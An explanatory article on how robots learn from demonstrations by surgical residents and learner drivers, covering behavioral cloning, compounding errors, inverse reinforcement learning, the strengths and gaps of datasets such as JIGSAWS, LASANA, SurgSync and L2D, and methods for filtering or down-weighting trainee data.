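# Learning safe behavior from trainee demonstrations in surgery and driving

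## How machines learn from demonstrations, and what changes when the demonstrator is a trainee

In imitation learning, a machine learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers use it for tasks, such as driving and surgery, whose rules nobody can write down and where trial and error would be slow or dangerous. In the late 1980s, an early neural network called ALVINN learned to drive from camera images. By 2026, research robots trained on recordings of people working by remote control could do much of the work of stitching silicone pads and pork belly.

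Most of the theory assumes that the person in the recording is good at the task. Surgical residents (qualified doctors training to be surgeons) and learner drivers make mistakes, correct some of them and improve over months. Engineers now use recordings of trainees as well as experts, but they disagree about what a machine can safely learn from the trainees.

### Copying the recorded actions

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task, as a sequence of situations and the action taken in each. When a surgical resident closes a wound with a remote-controlled robot, the situation at any moment is the camera image and the position of the instruments, and the action is the next small movement of each instrument. When a learner driver takes a bend, the situation is the road as the car's sensors register it, and the action is a steering angle and some pressure on a pedal. Both recordings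 are trainee demonstrations, meaning that the person doing the task is still learning it.

A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. The notation π(a | s; θ) stands for the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s, where θ is the set of the network's adjustable numbers.

The simplest way to get a policy out of demonstrations is behavioral cloning: train it to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, sets the method out as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer cuts the demonstrations into pairs of one situation and one action, then adjusts θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In symbols, training maximizes

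Σ log π(a | s; θ)

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, which computers handle better, and it does not change which θ comes out best. Engineers usually flip the sign and call the result a loss. A recorded action to which the policy gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.1 adds 2.3. For quantities that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, a common substitute is the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one.

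No term in that sum separates a good action from a bad one. The textbook states that cloning assumes the expert acts optimally, so every recorded action counts as correct. Disagreement between demonstrators also causes problems, because a squared-distance loss favors the average of the recorded actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a cup that some people grasp by the handle and others by the rim. The average of the two grasps can fail completely. Newer kinds of policy can represent several alternatives at once, which eases the problem but doesn't guarantee that the robot sticks to one of them.

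Cloning also does not account for what the demonstrator could perceive. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that is trained on recordings from clear weather and then drives in fog. The car copies speeds that were sensible for a driver who could see far ahead, and the recordings contain no examples of slowing down for fog.

### Why small errors grow

Suppose the demonstrators all kept to the middle of the lane around a bend. The cloned policy steers slightly wide, and the car ends up nearer the curb than any car in the recordings. The camera image is now unlike the training images, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. The gap between the situations in the training data and those a policy encounters when it acts is called distribution shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the result as a vicious cycle, in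 which each mistake affects the next input and the policy has never learned how to recover. Errors that build on one another are called compounding errors.

Even without the feedback, long tasks are unforgiving. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, divide the placing of one complete suture into 29 steps, from picking up the needle to cutting the thread. Imagine a policy that fails at each step 2% of the time, with failures independent of each other and any failure spoiling the run. The share of runs that stay intact is

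0.98²⁹ ≈ 0.56

or about 56%. A policy that is right 98% of the time at every step thus spoils nearly half its sutures. At a 5% failure rate only about 23% of runs survive.

The 2% figure is a generous illustration. When Nelson and colleagues tested each step separately on pork belly, with ten trials per step, their model succeeded in 64% of trials on average. If steps at those rates failed independently, chaining them would yield fewer than three complete sutures in a million attempts. They also ran the model from start to finish on an easier benchmark of five subtasks on a silicone pad. It picked up the needle and passed it between instruments in all 20 runs, completed the throw (driving the needle through the pad) in 12, and finished with a tied knot in 5. Three rival models finished no runs. *STITCH* (2024), on another suturing robot, reports the same pattern in earlier work, where methods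 for single subtasks succeed about 90% of the time but do much worse in sequence.

Distribution shift adds to this, because a slip raises the risk at every later step. In the worst case, where every step after the first slip goes wrong, the 2% policy gets about 7.3 of the 29 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.6 if each slip affected only its own step. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that because a cloned policy influences its own future inputs, its shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a policy with error rate ε on the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Growth is roughly linear if the policy has a low error rate in the situations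 it brings about itself and the expert could recover from those situations within a few steps. Their algorithm, DAgger, addresses the first condition by letting the policy act, asking the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, and retraining on all the data collected so far.

The worst case is even more severe for physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) presents control problems in which the error grows exponentially with task length, even though the expert is smooth and predictable and the system itself damps disturbances. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and returns a similarly simple policy. It applies to the hardest problems of this kind, and errors may grow much more slowly in a typical suture or bend. Policies that commit to short sequences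 of actions did better in the paper's experiments. In theory, plain cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of possible situations.

A low loss on recorded demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a policy can perform the task. A closed-loop test, in which the policy's own actions determine the situations that follow, gives stronger evidence.

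### Inferring the goal behind the actions

The other main approach is to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A reward function gives situations and actions numerical scores for how well they serve the task. Writing one by hand for driving would mean listing red lights, sidewalks, pedestrians and much else, then deciding exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses that example to introduce inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000. In this method, the machine uses the demonstrator's behavior to infer the reward function they seem to be pursuing. It can then search for a policy that scores well on that function, including in situations the demonstrator never met.

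The inference needs some assumption about how goals lead to actions. People do not always take the best action, so most researchers use the Boltzmann model of a noisily rational person:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and continuing from there, and β sets how reliably they choose the better option. Suppose the resident holds the needle at a poor angle and can either regrip it, with Q = 2, or push on, with Q = 1. At β = 0, the two choices are equally likely. At β = 1, the model predicts regripping 73% of the time, and at β = 5, over 99%.

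The computer infers the resident's goal by calculating how likely the recorded actions would be under each candidate reward function, then assigning more probability to the candidates that make those actions most likely. One careless push at a bad angle is therefore mild evidence about the goal, and the many other actions in the recording can outweigh it.

A recording of behavior, however long, is consistent with more than one reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behavior optimal, so it fits any recording. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. And the recorded behavior may be optimal under two different goals. For example, a driver who slows at a crossing with a speed bump may care about pedestrians or about the suspension, and we could tell which only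 by observing the driver at a crossing without a bump.

Under the Boltzmann model, more than one reward function can still explain the same behavior. Doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same probabilities, as does adding a constant to the Q-values of all actions in a situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general rule that if two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann policy, no learning algorithm based on such policies can tell them apart. Ng and Russell chose among the possible rewards by preferring simple ones that put the expert's action clearly ahead of the next best, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee finding the true goal. More varied evidence can also help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that different sources, such as behavior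 and people's comparisons between attempts, may each rule out rewards that the other cannot.

### What a trainee changes

Both approaches lean on a demonstrator who is close to optimal and stays the same throughout. Trainees break that assumption in three ways.

Trainees make more errors than experts do, and behavioral cloning reproduces those errors along with everything else. Inverse reinforcement learning handles random slips better, since a lower β accounts for them, but it handles habitual errors badly. If a learner driver brakes too late at every junction, the best-fitting reward function is likely to be one that favors late braking.

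Trainees' behavior also changes over time. Learning methods usually assume that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed during recording, which Giles and Chan (2020) call stationarity in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. A policy cloned from a resident's whole first year blends the clumsy early sutures with the competent late ones, and may match nothing the resident ever did. Wrongly assuming stationarity also undermines reward inference. Giles and Chan simulated a demonstrator learning to navigate a small grid, with 25 candidate reward functions that each started at 4% probability. After 181 recorded attempts, an observer that treated the demonstrator as fixed had barely moved above 4% for the true reward function. Adjusting β does not fix this, because, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, the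 Boltzmann model describes a person who optimizes imperfectly and does not account for learning.

Finally, a supervisor may step in. A driving instructor has a second brake pedal, and a senior surgeon can take over the instruments. The recording then shows the supervisor's actions, and unless someone has marked the handover, the instructor's braking looks like the learner's in the training data. Nobody finds out whether the learner would have stopped in time, either. Roboticists have a related problem when people take control from a struggling robot. *Physical AI* describes Sirius, a system that uses the history of such interventions to weight each stretch of data.

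### Four views of trainee data

Researchers have responded to these difficulties in four ways. Some discard trainee demonstrations or give them less weight, so the policy mostly copies competent performance. Others use learning from a learner, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses how a demonstrator's behavior changes as they improve. A third group fits a reward function to people's grades of the attempts, which can be preference rankings (judgments that one recorded attempt is better than another) or skill ratings (structured scores for a recorded performance). A fourth group pairs mistakes with their corrections and trains the policy on recovery demonstrations, which start from a mistake or bad position and show how to get out of it.

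## What recordings of surgical trainees and learner drivers contain

The four views require different things from a recording. Discounting poor performances requires a reliable sign of which ones are poor. Learning from a learner requires several attempts by the same person, in order. Fitting a reward function to grades requires graders who agree, and training on corrections requires labels for where each mistake began and who corrected it. Researchers built most of the public datasets for other purposes, chiefly to grade surgeons automatically, so each dataset meets some of these requirements more or less by chance.

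### JIGSAWS: eight surgeons at a bench

JIGSAWS, which Johns Hopkins University and the robot maker Intuitive Surgical released in 2014, is still one of the most widely used collections of robotic surgery exercises. Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues (2024) describe the set-up in *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery*. Eight surgeons used a da Vinci robot to attempt each of three tasks five times: suturing a cut marked on a piece of fabric, tying knots around a flexible tube, and passing a needle through small metal hoops. The robot logged the motion of its instruments and hand controls 30 times a second while two cameras filmed. Annotators split each attempt into gestures, such as positioning the needle or pulling the suture through. A surgeon also watched each video and gave it a skill rating from 6 to 30, the sum of six scores from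 1 to 5 for qualities such as respect for tissue and flow of operation.

Eight people performing three tasks five times each would make 120 trials, but data corruption ruined some of them, and published counts of the rest differ. *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (Sharon, Geftler and colleagues, 2025) gives 101. *A benchmark for video-based laparoscopic skill analysis and assessment* (Funke, Bodenstedt and colleagues, 2026) counts 39 suturing, 36 knot-tying and 28 needle-passing videos, or 103 in total. The average ratings that Hendricks and colleagues publish support 103. Ratings are whole numbers, so the novices' knot-tying average of 10.6875 is possible only if the number of those trials is a multiple of 16. The same reasoning applied to the other averages gives 46 novice, 28 intermediate and 29 expert trials, which also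 add up to 103. At the average lengths that Funke and colleagues list, the dataset lasts about two hours and forty minutes.

### Nearly half the suturing gestures contain a marked error

JIGSAWS originally had no error labels. *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (Hutchinson, Li and colleagues, 2021) added them for suturing and needle passing. Its rubric separates executional errors, where a movement fails, from procedural errors, where the surgeon skips, repeats or reorders steps.

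To find executional errors, two or three annotators watched the clip of each gesture and looked for four faults: repeated attempts, a dropped needle, a needle held at the wrong angle, and an instrument that left the camera's view. The wrong-angle fault applied only to gestures meant to reposition the needle in the grasper. When the surgeon was pushing the needle through the fabric, the repeated-attempts label also covered pushing it sideways instead of along its curve, which may tear tissue in a patient. The two faults shared a label because the annotators could rarely tell them apart.

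The annotators found at least one fault in 345 of 750 suturing gestures (46%) and 159 of 513 needle-passing gestures (31%). The rate depended heavily on the type of gesture.

| Gesture | Suturing: share with an error | Needle passing: share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the needle | 28% | 37% |
| Positioning the needle | 13% | 47% |
| Pushing the needle through | 50% | 15% |
| Transferring the needle from left to right | 60% | 28% |
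| Moving to the center with the needle | 5% | 10% |
| Pulling the suture with the left hand | 74% | 41% |
| Orienting the needle | 58% | 11% |
| Tightening the suture with the right hand | 46% | one example only |

Some of the differences have simple causes. The hoop is a smaller target than a dot on fabric, so surgeons needed more tries to line the needle up with it. In suturing, the needle's tip disappears under the fabric, so surgeons often had to search for the exit point.

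The table's highest figure, for pulling the suture, is easy to misread because almost all of those faults were instruments leaving the picture, and the surgeons were not allowed to move the camera. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that a hand-over-hand pull would have kept the instruments in view, so the label does reflect a choice of technique. Still, 154 of the 388 suturing faults were instruments out of view, whereas the surgeons dropped the needle only three times. A policy trained to avoid everything marked as an error would be trained in large part to keep the instruments in view.

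Detecting procedural errors has a similar weakness. Hutchinson and colleagues graphed the accepted orders of gestures and had a program flag every departure from them. It found at least one departure in 18 of 39 suturing trials and 15 of 28 needle-passing trials. In suturing, the self-declared experts averaged 1.1 departures per trial, close to the novices' 1.2 and well above the intermediates' 0.2. One expert repeatedly departed from the graph in a harmless way that nobody else did, while the novices' departures looked random. The method cannot distinguish a personal style from a lapse, and a system that learns from the data needs to treat the two in opposite ways.

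Suturing trials with more procedural errors tended to get lower skill ratings (a correlation of −0.51), but in needle passing the link was weak and could have been due to chance. The experience groups also differed clearly in executional errors in suturing, but not in needle passing.

### Declared experience is a poor guide to a given attempt

JIGSAWS labels its surgeons by hours on the robot: novices had under 10, intermediates 10 to 100, and experts over 100. Many researchers later trained software to predict these labels and treated success as proof that the software could recognize skill. But when Hendricks and colleagues compared the labels with skill ratings, they found little agreement. In knot tying, novices averaged 10.7 out of 30, intermediates 17.1 and experts 17.7. In suturing, intermediates averaged 25.1, while experts averaged 16.3, slightly below the novices' 17.5. In needle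 passing, average ratings fell with experience, from 16.0 for novices to 14.0 for intermediates and 12.4 for experts.

The results in Hendricks and colleagues' paper don't quite support their conclusion that performance in JIGSAWS is unrelated to hours of training. The gap between novices and experts in knot tying was large and, by their own test, very unlikely to arise by chance. More importantly, the dataset has only two experts and two intermediates. The test treats each trial as separate evidence, but ten trials by the same two people provide little evidence about experts in general.

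The fixed camera may also have hampered experienced surgeons, who are used to moving it. A single rater scored everything, but the scores probably reflect something real, because the acceleration of the instruments correlated with several of them in all three tasks. Hours on the robot therefore seem to be a poor guide to the quality of a particular attempt, and keeping only the experts' suturing from JIGSAWS would discard the best suturing in the dataset.

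### LASANA: more trainees, better ratings and no names

LASANA, the dataset that Funke and colleagues published in 2026, is far larger, with 1,270 videos and about 76 hours of footage. It covers laparoscopy, in which the surgeon works through small incisions with long hand-held instruments and watches a screen. The 70 participants, 58 medical students and 12 clinicians, worked in a training box. Their tasks were to move rubber objects between pegs, cut a circle out of gauze, cut open an outer balloon without piercing the water-filled one inside, and close a slit in a rubber drain with a suture and knot.

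The students were recorded four times during a course. Their first attempt came after a lecture and instructional videos, the second after guided practice, and the third and fourth after sessions of practicing alone. Fifty students returned for two more recordings as part of a study of caffeine, which made no significant difference to their performance.

Three raters scored each video from 1 to 5 on depth perception, efficiency, use of both hands and handling of tissue. Raters differ in generosity. On the suturing task one averaged 12.1 out of 20 and another 14.5. Funke and colleagues therefore converted each score before averaging:

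adjusted score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

An adjusted score of 1 means the attempt was one standard deviation better than that rater's average. Agreement between pairs of raters, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.80 for suturing and 0.75 for the balloon but only 0.49 for cutting the circle. Funke and colleagues advise against using the circle task to test automatic grading.

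The ratings closely track speed. In suturing, the rank correlation between a video's length and its rating was −0.91, so ranking the attempts by rating gives nearly the same order as ranking them from fastest to slowest. Errors that take time to fix were associated with larger drops in rating. Attempts with a dropped needle scored 1.07 standard deviations lower than those without. The difference was only 0.37 for a knot that failed to close the slit, even though closing it was the point of the exercise, and 0.23 for stitches that missed the marked dots. A machine that learned its goal from these ratings could end up prioritizing speed over closing the wound.

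LASANA also labels errors separately, so researchers don't have to rely on the totals. The needle fell in 49% of suturing videos, and an object fell within view in 36% of the peg videos. In 27% of the balloon videos, the participant opened the inner balloon so badly that more than half the water escaped. Each label records only whether the error occurred in the video, not how many times or when. Software can learn from the label that a needle fell at some point in four and a half minutes, but to train it on corrections, someone would have to find the moment the needle fell.

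Some of the worst attempts are missing from the recordings. Funke and colleagues started with 335 recordings per task and dropped those that used unsuitable materials, showed incorrect technique or ran too long (over six minutes for the peg task and usually over ten for the others). They shortened and kept long suturing videos if the participant had completed at least one throw of the knot.

Funke and colleagues' public files contain hundreds of attempts by people who were improving, but privacy protection prevents outsiders from putting any one person's attempts in order. This is the greatest loss for learning from a learner. Funke and colleagues know who made each video and when, and their charts show ratings rising over the first three recordings and then leveling off. However, they gave the public files random names and have said they will not publish participant codes or trial numbers.

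### Eighteen residents over six months

Sharon and colleagues designed their study around that order. They recruited 21 surgical residents at an Israeli hospital, none of whom had used a surgical robot. The residents were in their first to sixth years and worked in specialties including urology and neurosurgery. Once a month for six months, each resident came to the laboratory before, during and after a 26-hour hospital shift. At every visit they moved rings between towers, tied a knot and sutured a silicone wound with a da Vinci Research Kit, the laboratory version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Eighteen residents finished, which gives 972 trials (18 residents × 6 months × 3 visits × 3 tasks).

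The recordings include video, instrument motion sampled 100 times a second, and scans of the sutured pads. Sharon and colleagues measured how long each trial took, how far the instruments traveled, and how quickly they rotated, since skilled surgeons turn their wrists faster. All three measures improved significantly over the six shifts in all three tasks.

The size of the improvement is harder to state, because the paper gives test statistics and learning curves without percentages. The statistics do allow a rough conversion. For an F statistic with degrees of freedom d₁ and d₂, the share of variation that an effect accounts for is

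F·d₁ / (F·d₁ + d₂)

after setting aside stable differences between people and the other effects in the model. For suturing time, F was 71.43 with 5 and 65 degrees of freedom, which works out at 85%. The same sum gives 83% for the time to move the rings and 53% for the time to tie the knot. At the other extreme, the month of training accounted for only about 21% of the variation in how far the instruments traveled during knot tying. These figures measure how consistently the residents changed from month to month. They don't reveal how many seconds anyone saved.

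Progress was also uneven. Between shifts, the residents forgot some of what they had learned, and fatigue may have affected their performance. They kept operating in their own specialties throughout, so some of their improvement may have come from outside the laboratory.

None of the three measures captures accuracy. A resident who sutured faster but missed more of the marked targets would count as having improved, and Sharon and colleagues warn that speed and accuracy trade off. They scanned the pads, which could show whether accuracy changed, but left that analysis for later. They also gave the residents no feedback on their performance, so a resident could have become very efficient at a poor technique. The labels mark interruptions, such as a ring falling out of reach, a suture breaking or the robot crashing, but not ordinary mistakes. Sharon and colleagues promised to release the data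 once a journal accepted the paper.

### SurgSync and the meaning of "expert"

*SurgSync* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has more realistic material, with recordings of 13 people performing 214 exercises with a da Vinci Research Kit, mostly on chicken, beef and pork. The paper groups the participants as novice (four people with little knowledge of the robot), experienced (five who were familiar with it) and professional (four surgeons).

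The public release has 205 recordings, and its documentation, also titled *SurgSync*, renames the groups novice, intermediate and expert. The original definitions combine familiarity with a research robot and membership of the surgical profession, and an "intermediate" may never have operated on anyone, although the new names suggest a single scale of surgical skill. This matters beyond SurgSync because Open-H-Embodiment, the large surgical collection used for the suturing tests by Nelson and colleagues, includes part of the data.

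The skill labels are also tangled up with other differences between the recordings.

| Task | Novice | Experienced | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing and knot tying | 15 | 48 | 41 |
| Moving objects between pegs | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Handling tissue | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Dissection | 6 | 24 | 41 |

An engineer who kept only the professionals' recordings would have no examples of two of the four tasks. Zhou and colleagues also used one recording program for 35 of the 37 novice recordings and another for 79 of the 82 professional ones. The first program captured about four frames a second at uneven intervals, and the second captured a steady ten. Software trained to tell surgeons from beginners could therefore succeed by detecting which program made the recording.

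One experienced user rated the skill shown in 43 recordings of suturing and knot-tying by eight people. The public release includes labels for phases, steps, gestures and contact with tissue, but not for errors. It also omits the operators' identities, so nobody outside the project can trace one person's progress.

### L2D: learner drivers in German traffic

The largest collection of trainee driving comes from German driving schools. Yaak prepared the dataset, Learning to Drive (L2D), with the robotics team at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and announced it in *LeRobot goes to driving school*. Over three years, Yaak fitted 60 electric Kias in 30 cities with the same six cameras and sensors. The cars recorded position, speed, steering angle, pedals, gear and turn signals. Yaak calls the driving of learners with 10 to 50 hours of experience "student policies" and that of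 instructors with at least 10,000 hours of teaching "expert policies."

Learners and instructors both drove the tasks that a European license requires, including roundabouts and railroad crossings. Yaak gives similar situations the same task number, so a researcher can compare how a learner and an instructor handle a roundabout. None of the surgical datasets has such a close match between trainees and experts in real working conditions.

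According to Yaak, the expert policies "have zero driving mistakes" and count as optimal. The announcement gives no evidence for this, and it neither defines a mistake nor describes any review of the instructors' driving. Recordings are classed as expert because an instructor was driving, so the claim is an assumption about instructors. The 10,000 hours refer to teaching, much of which an instructor spends in the passenger seat. Instructors very likely drive better than their pupils, but it would be remarkable if they made no mistakes across a fleet of 60 cars over three years.

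*LeRobot goes to driving school* (Hugging Face, 2025) lists speed limits and turn signals among the information recorded in L2D, so anyone with the full data could partly check the instructors' driving by counting how often they exceeded the limit or turned without signaling. Yaak has published no such count. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the expert label as a record of who was driving. The experts in JIGSAWS also looked like a safe choice until Hendricks and colleagues compared them with the ratings.

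The labels for learners' errors are also in doubt. Yaak planned to publish L2D in stages, each including the last, and promised written explanations of the learners' mistakes starting with the third numbered release (R3). The announcement includes a clip of a learner who steers jerkily to avoid drifting into the lane of an oncoming truck. The clip shows both a mistake and its correction, which is the kind of example the fourth view depends on.

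There is no public evidence that the explanations have been released. The Hugging Face version of the announcement described more than 5,000 hours of driving and 90 terabytes of data. Seven months after its files last changed, Yaak's public repository, *L2D*, still held only 9.62 gigabytes, about a ten-thousandth of the 90 terabytes. In May 2026, the launch announcement from March 2025 was still at the top of Yaak's news page. A Yaak developer, sandhawalia, repaired a link to the data that month in *data parquet fix*, so the repository was still being maintained, but the repair did not mention a new release. This evidence confirms an early, small release but not the later ones. Anyone who wants to study learners' errors in L2D should expect to label the errors themselves.

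Yaak doesn't list a signal for instructor interventions either. The published fields include the brake but not who pressed it. They also lack a driver identifier, so researchers can't compare the same learner's 10th and 50th hours.

### Coaches on a race track

Track driving offers a better record of what the supervisor did. In *Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning*, Gopinath, Cui and colleagues (2024) built an automatic driving coach using recordings of professional race-track instruction, in which a teacher tells a student what to do during the drive. Such recordings are scarce, so they added more plentiful recordings of people driving without a teacher. They tested the coach on students in a racing simulator and demonstrated it in an instrumented car on a real circuit. In the simulator, students who received its instructions got better at staying within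 the track limits.

The timing of the teacher's instructions is the valuable part for imitation learning. An instruction shows when an expert saw something to change and what the expert wanted instead, and the car's motion then shows how the student responded. But an instruction does not always imply a mistake, because coaches also talk students through a bend before anything has gone wrong. The lesson also concerns fast driving on a closed course, where there are no pedestrians.

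### New drivers on public roads

The best evidence of what new drivers do in ordinary traffic comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers fit cameras and motion sensors to people's own cars and record their usual driving. Simons-Morton and colleagues (2011), in *Crash and Risky Driving Involvement Among Novice Adolescent Drivers and Their Parents*, followed 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months and counted crashes and near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision. The teenagers had 279, and their parents, driving the same cars, had 34. The teenagers' rate was about four times their parents' rate.

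A later study, *Crash Risk and Risky Driving Behavior Among Adolescents During Learner and Independent Driving Periods* (Gershon and colleagues, 2018), recorded 90 teenagers from the learner's permit, when a parent still sat beside them, into their first year of driving alone. The rate of crashes and near-crashes was eight times as high in the first three months with a license as in the last three months on the permit.

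A sudden loss of skill can hardly explain the eightfold difference after the teenagers passed their test. A supervising parent spots hazards, talks the learner out of risks and probably picks easier trips. Supervised recordings therefore show what the learner and supervisor achieve together, and overstate the learner's own skill. The same caution applies to L2D, where every learner has a professional instructor in the next seat.

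### How the datasets compare

| Data | Are errors labeled? | Are one person's attempts linked in time order? | Is the supervisor's intervention recorded? | Real patients or traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS, with the rubric of Hutchinson and colleagues | Yes, by gesture, for two of three tasks | Yes, up to five attempts per task | None described | No, bench models |
| LASANA | Yes or no for each video | Known to the researchers but withheld | None described | No, training box |
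| Resident study by Sharon and colleagues | Interruptions only | Yes, 18 sessions over six months | No feedback given | No, bench models |
| SurgSync | No | No, operators' identities withheld | None described | No, mostly animal tissue |
| L2D | Promised, release unconfirmed | No driver identifier listed | No separate signal listed | Real traffic |
| Track coaching | Indirectly, through the coach's instructions | Within a lesson | Yes, as instructions | No, simulator and closed circuit |
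| Naturalistic studies of teenagers | Crashes, near-crashes and hard maneuvers | Yes, over a year or more | Only what the in-car cameras catch | Real traffic |

JIGSAWS is the only surgical dataset that lets outside researchers match marked errors to one person's successive attempts. It covers eight people, who had no formal training between attempts. None of the surgical datasets involves a patient, so the recordings cannot show which of the marked errors would have done harm, or how a senior surgeon would have stepped in to prevent it.

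## The case for removing or discounting trainee data

The simplest way to handle a bad demonstration is to avoid copying it. A policy cloned from both trainees and experts picks up errors roughly in proportion to how often they occur. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the example of a robot that copies people who keep missing a puck, and so learns to hit it only occasionally.

In surgery and driving, a few bad moments cause most of the harm. A resident can place thirty sound stitches and then tear a vessel, and a learner can drive well for an hour before pulling out in front of a truck. Both recordings look good on average, but a policy that reproduced either of them faithfully would be unfit for use.

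### What a mixture does to a policy

Suppose an engineer has recordings of 30 trainees and 10 experts facing the same decision, such as the angle at which to drive a needle. The trainees get it wrong 40% of the time and the experts 5%. A policy that samples from the recorded actions errs

(30 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.05) / 40 ≈ 31%

of the time. If each trainee attempt counts for only 0.2 of an expert attempt, the sum becomes 2.9 / 16, or about 18%. The difference grows when a task strings several such decisions together. The last column below assumes that errors are independent.

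| Weight of a trainee attempt | Errors per decision | Chance of five correct decisions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 37% |
| 0 | 5% | 77% |

Even a heavy discount leaves much of the damage, because the trainees outnumber the experts three to one. Getting below 10% would require a weight of less than 0.06. At that weight, the thirty trainee attempts would count for less than two expert ones, so the engineer might as well delete them.

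But a policy that always takes the most common action instead of sampling gets this decision right with or without the discount, since the correct action has 27.5 of the 40 votes. Discounting changes its choice only when most trainees make the same mistake. If trainees chose one particular wrong action 70% of the time, that action would have 21.5 of the 40 votes and win. With trainee votes weighted at 0.2, it would have 4.7 of 16 and lose.

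In that last case, discounting the trainee data fixes the policy only because the engineer already knew who the trainees were. A program that judged skill by agreement with the majority would rate the trainees as the skilled ones.

### Scoring, sorting and dropping

Filtering is the bluntest method. The engineer scores every demonstration and discards the worst. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) keeps every demonstration whose score W, where higher means worse, is no greater than the (1 − ρ) quantile, with ρ being the fraction to discard. With 40 demonstrations and ρ = 0.25, the engineer discards the ten worst.

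It is hard to choose a score for filtering demonstrations. Filtering JIGSAWS by hours of experience would discard its best suturing, and filtering LASANA by its skill ratings would mostly keep the fastest attempts. *Learning from the Best* (2026) instead scores demonstrations by smoothness, using a measure that rehabilitation researchers developed for human movement. On the simulated Transport task, a policy trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations had a 16% higher success rate. On a real block-pushing task, using a related measure of the path's shape to select half the data gave a 20% improvement.

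Engineers can also filter demonstrations by outcome. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy, lets it attempt the task, and uses its successes and failures to decide which demonstrations to drop. The argument is that human ideas of quality don't always match what a robot can do. A surgeon's elegant one-handed turn of the needle, for example, may be useless to a gripper that can't repeat it. But the robot has to be able to fail without harming a patient, so in surgery the method is restricted to simulators and bench models.

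Some of the evidence for selecting driving data has little to do with the driver's skill. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) cites a planner that trained on 10% of a dataset, performed as well as one trained on all of it, and had significantly fewer collisions. The selection favored difficult traffic scenarios, regardless of who was driving. Removing all the learner drivers from a dataset might also remove many of those scenarios.

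### Estimating skill from the recordings themselves

Filtering discards whole recordings, including the good parts. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) proposed a finer-grained method, ILEED, in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It estimates how skilled each person is in each kind of situation, using a record of who made each demonstration and no ratings.

ILEED assumes that a demonstrator sometimes follows the ideal policy and otherwise acts at random. If there are |A| possible actions, the probability that person i takes action a in situation s is

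P(a | s, i) = ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

where π is the ideal policy and ρᵢ(s) is the person's expertise, between 0 and 1. With four possible actions and an expertise of 0.6, someone takes the ideal action 70% of the time and each of the others 10%.

The program calculates a person's expertise in a given situation from two lists of numbers. One describes the skills the situation calls for, and the other describes how much of each skill the person has. The program multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the results and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A resident can therefore score high on tying knots and low on placing the needle.

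Training adjusts the policy π and both lists together to maximize the sum of log P(a | s, i) over every recorded action. Actions from people with low expertise influence π less, because the random term already accounts for them. After training, the robot uses π alone. If everyone's expertise is 1, the method reduces to behavioral cloning.

In one simulated test, a character had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles, and only one of ten demonstrators was competent. Cloning earned an average reward of 0.18 out of about 1, while ILEED earned 0.91. The other nine demonstrators took random actions 99% of the time, so the data matched ILEED's assumption exactly.

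Human data is a harder test. Beliaev and colleagues used 300 demonstrations of a robot arm placing a square nut on a rod, with 100 from each of three pairs of operators, graded "better," "okay" and "worse." They compared ILEED with a strong form of cloning whose network keeps a memory of recent steps.

| Training data | Cloning, success rate | ILEED, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better operators only (100) | 66.0% | 72.7% |
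| Okay operators only (100) | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Worse operators only (100) | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Worse and okay (200) | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Better and worse (200) | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All (300) | 78.0% | 78.0% |

These results complicate the case for deleting trainee data. Quality matters, since 100 demonstrations from the better operators worked better than 200 from the others. But adding the worst operators' demonstrations to the best ones raised cloning's success rate by seven points, and using all the demonstrations raised it by twelve. ILEED helped most when data was scarce and made no difference on the full set.

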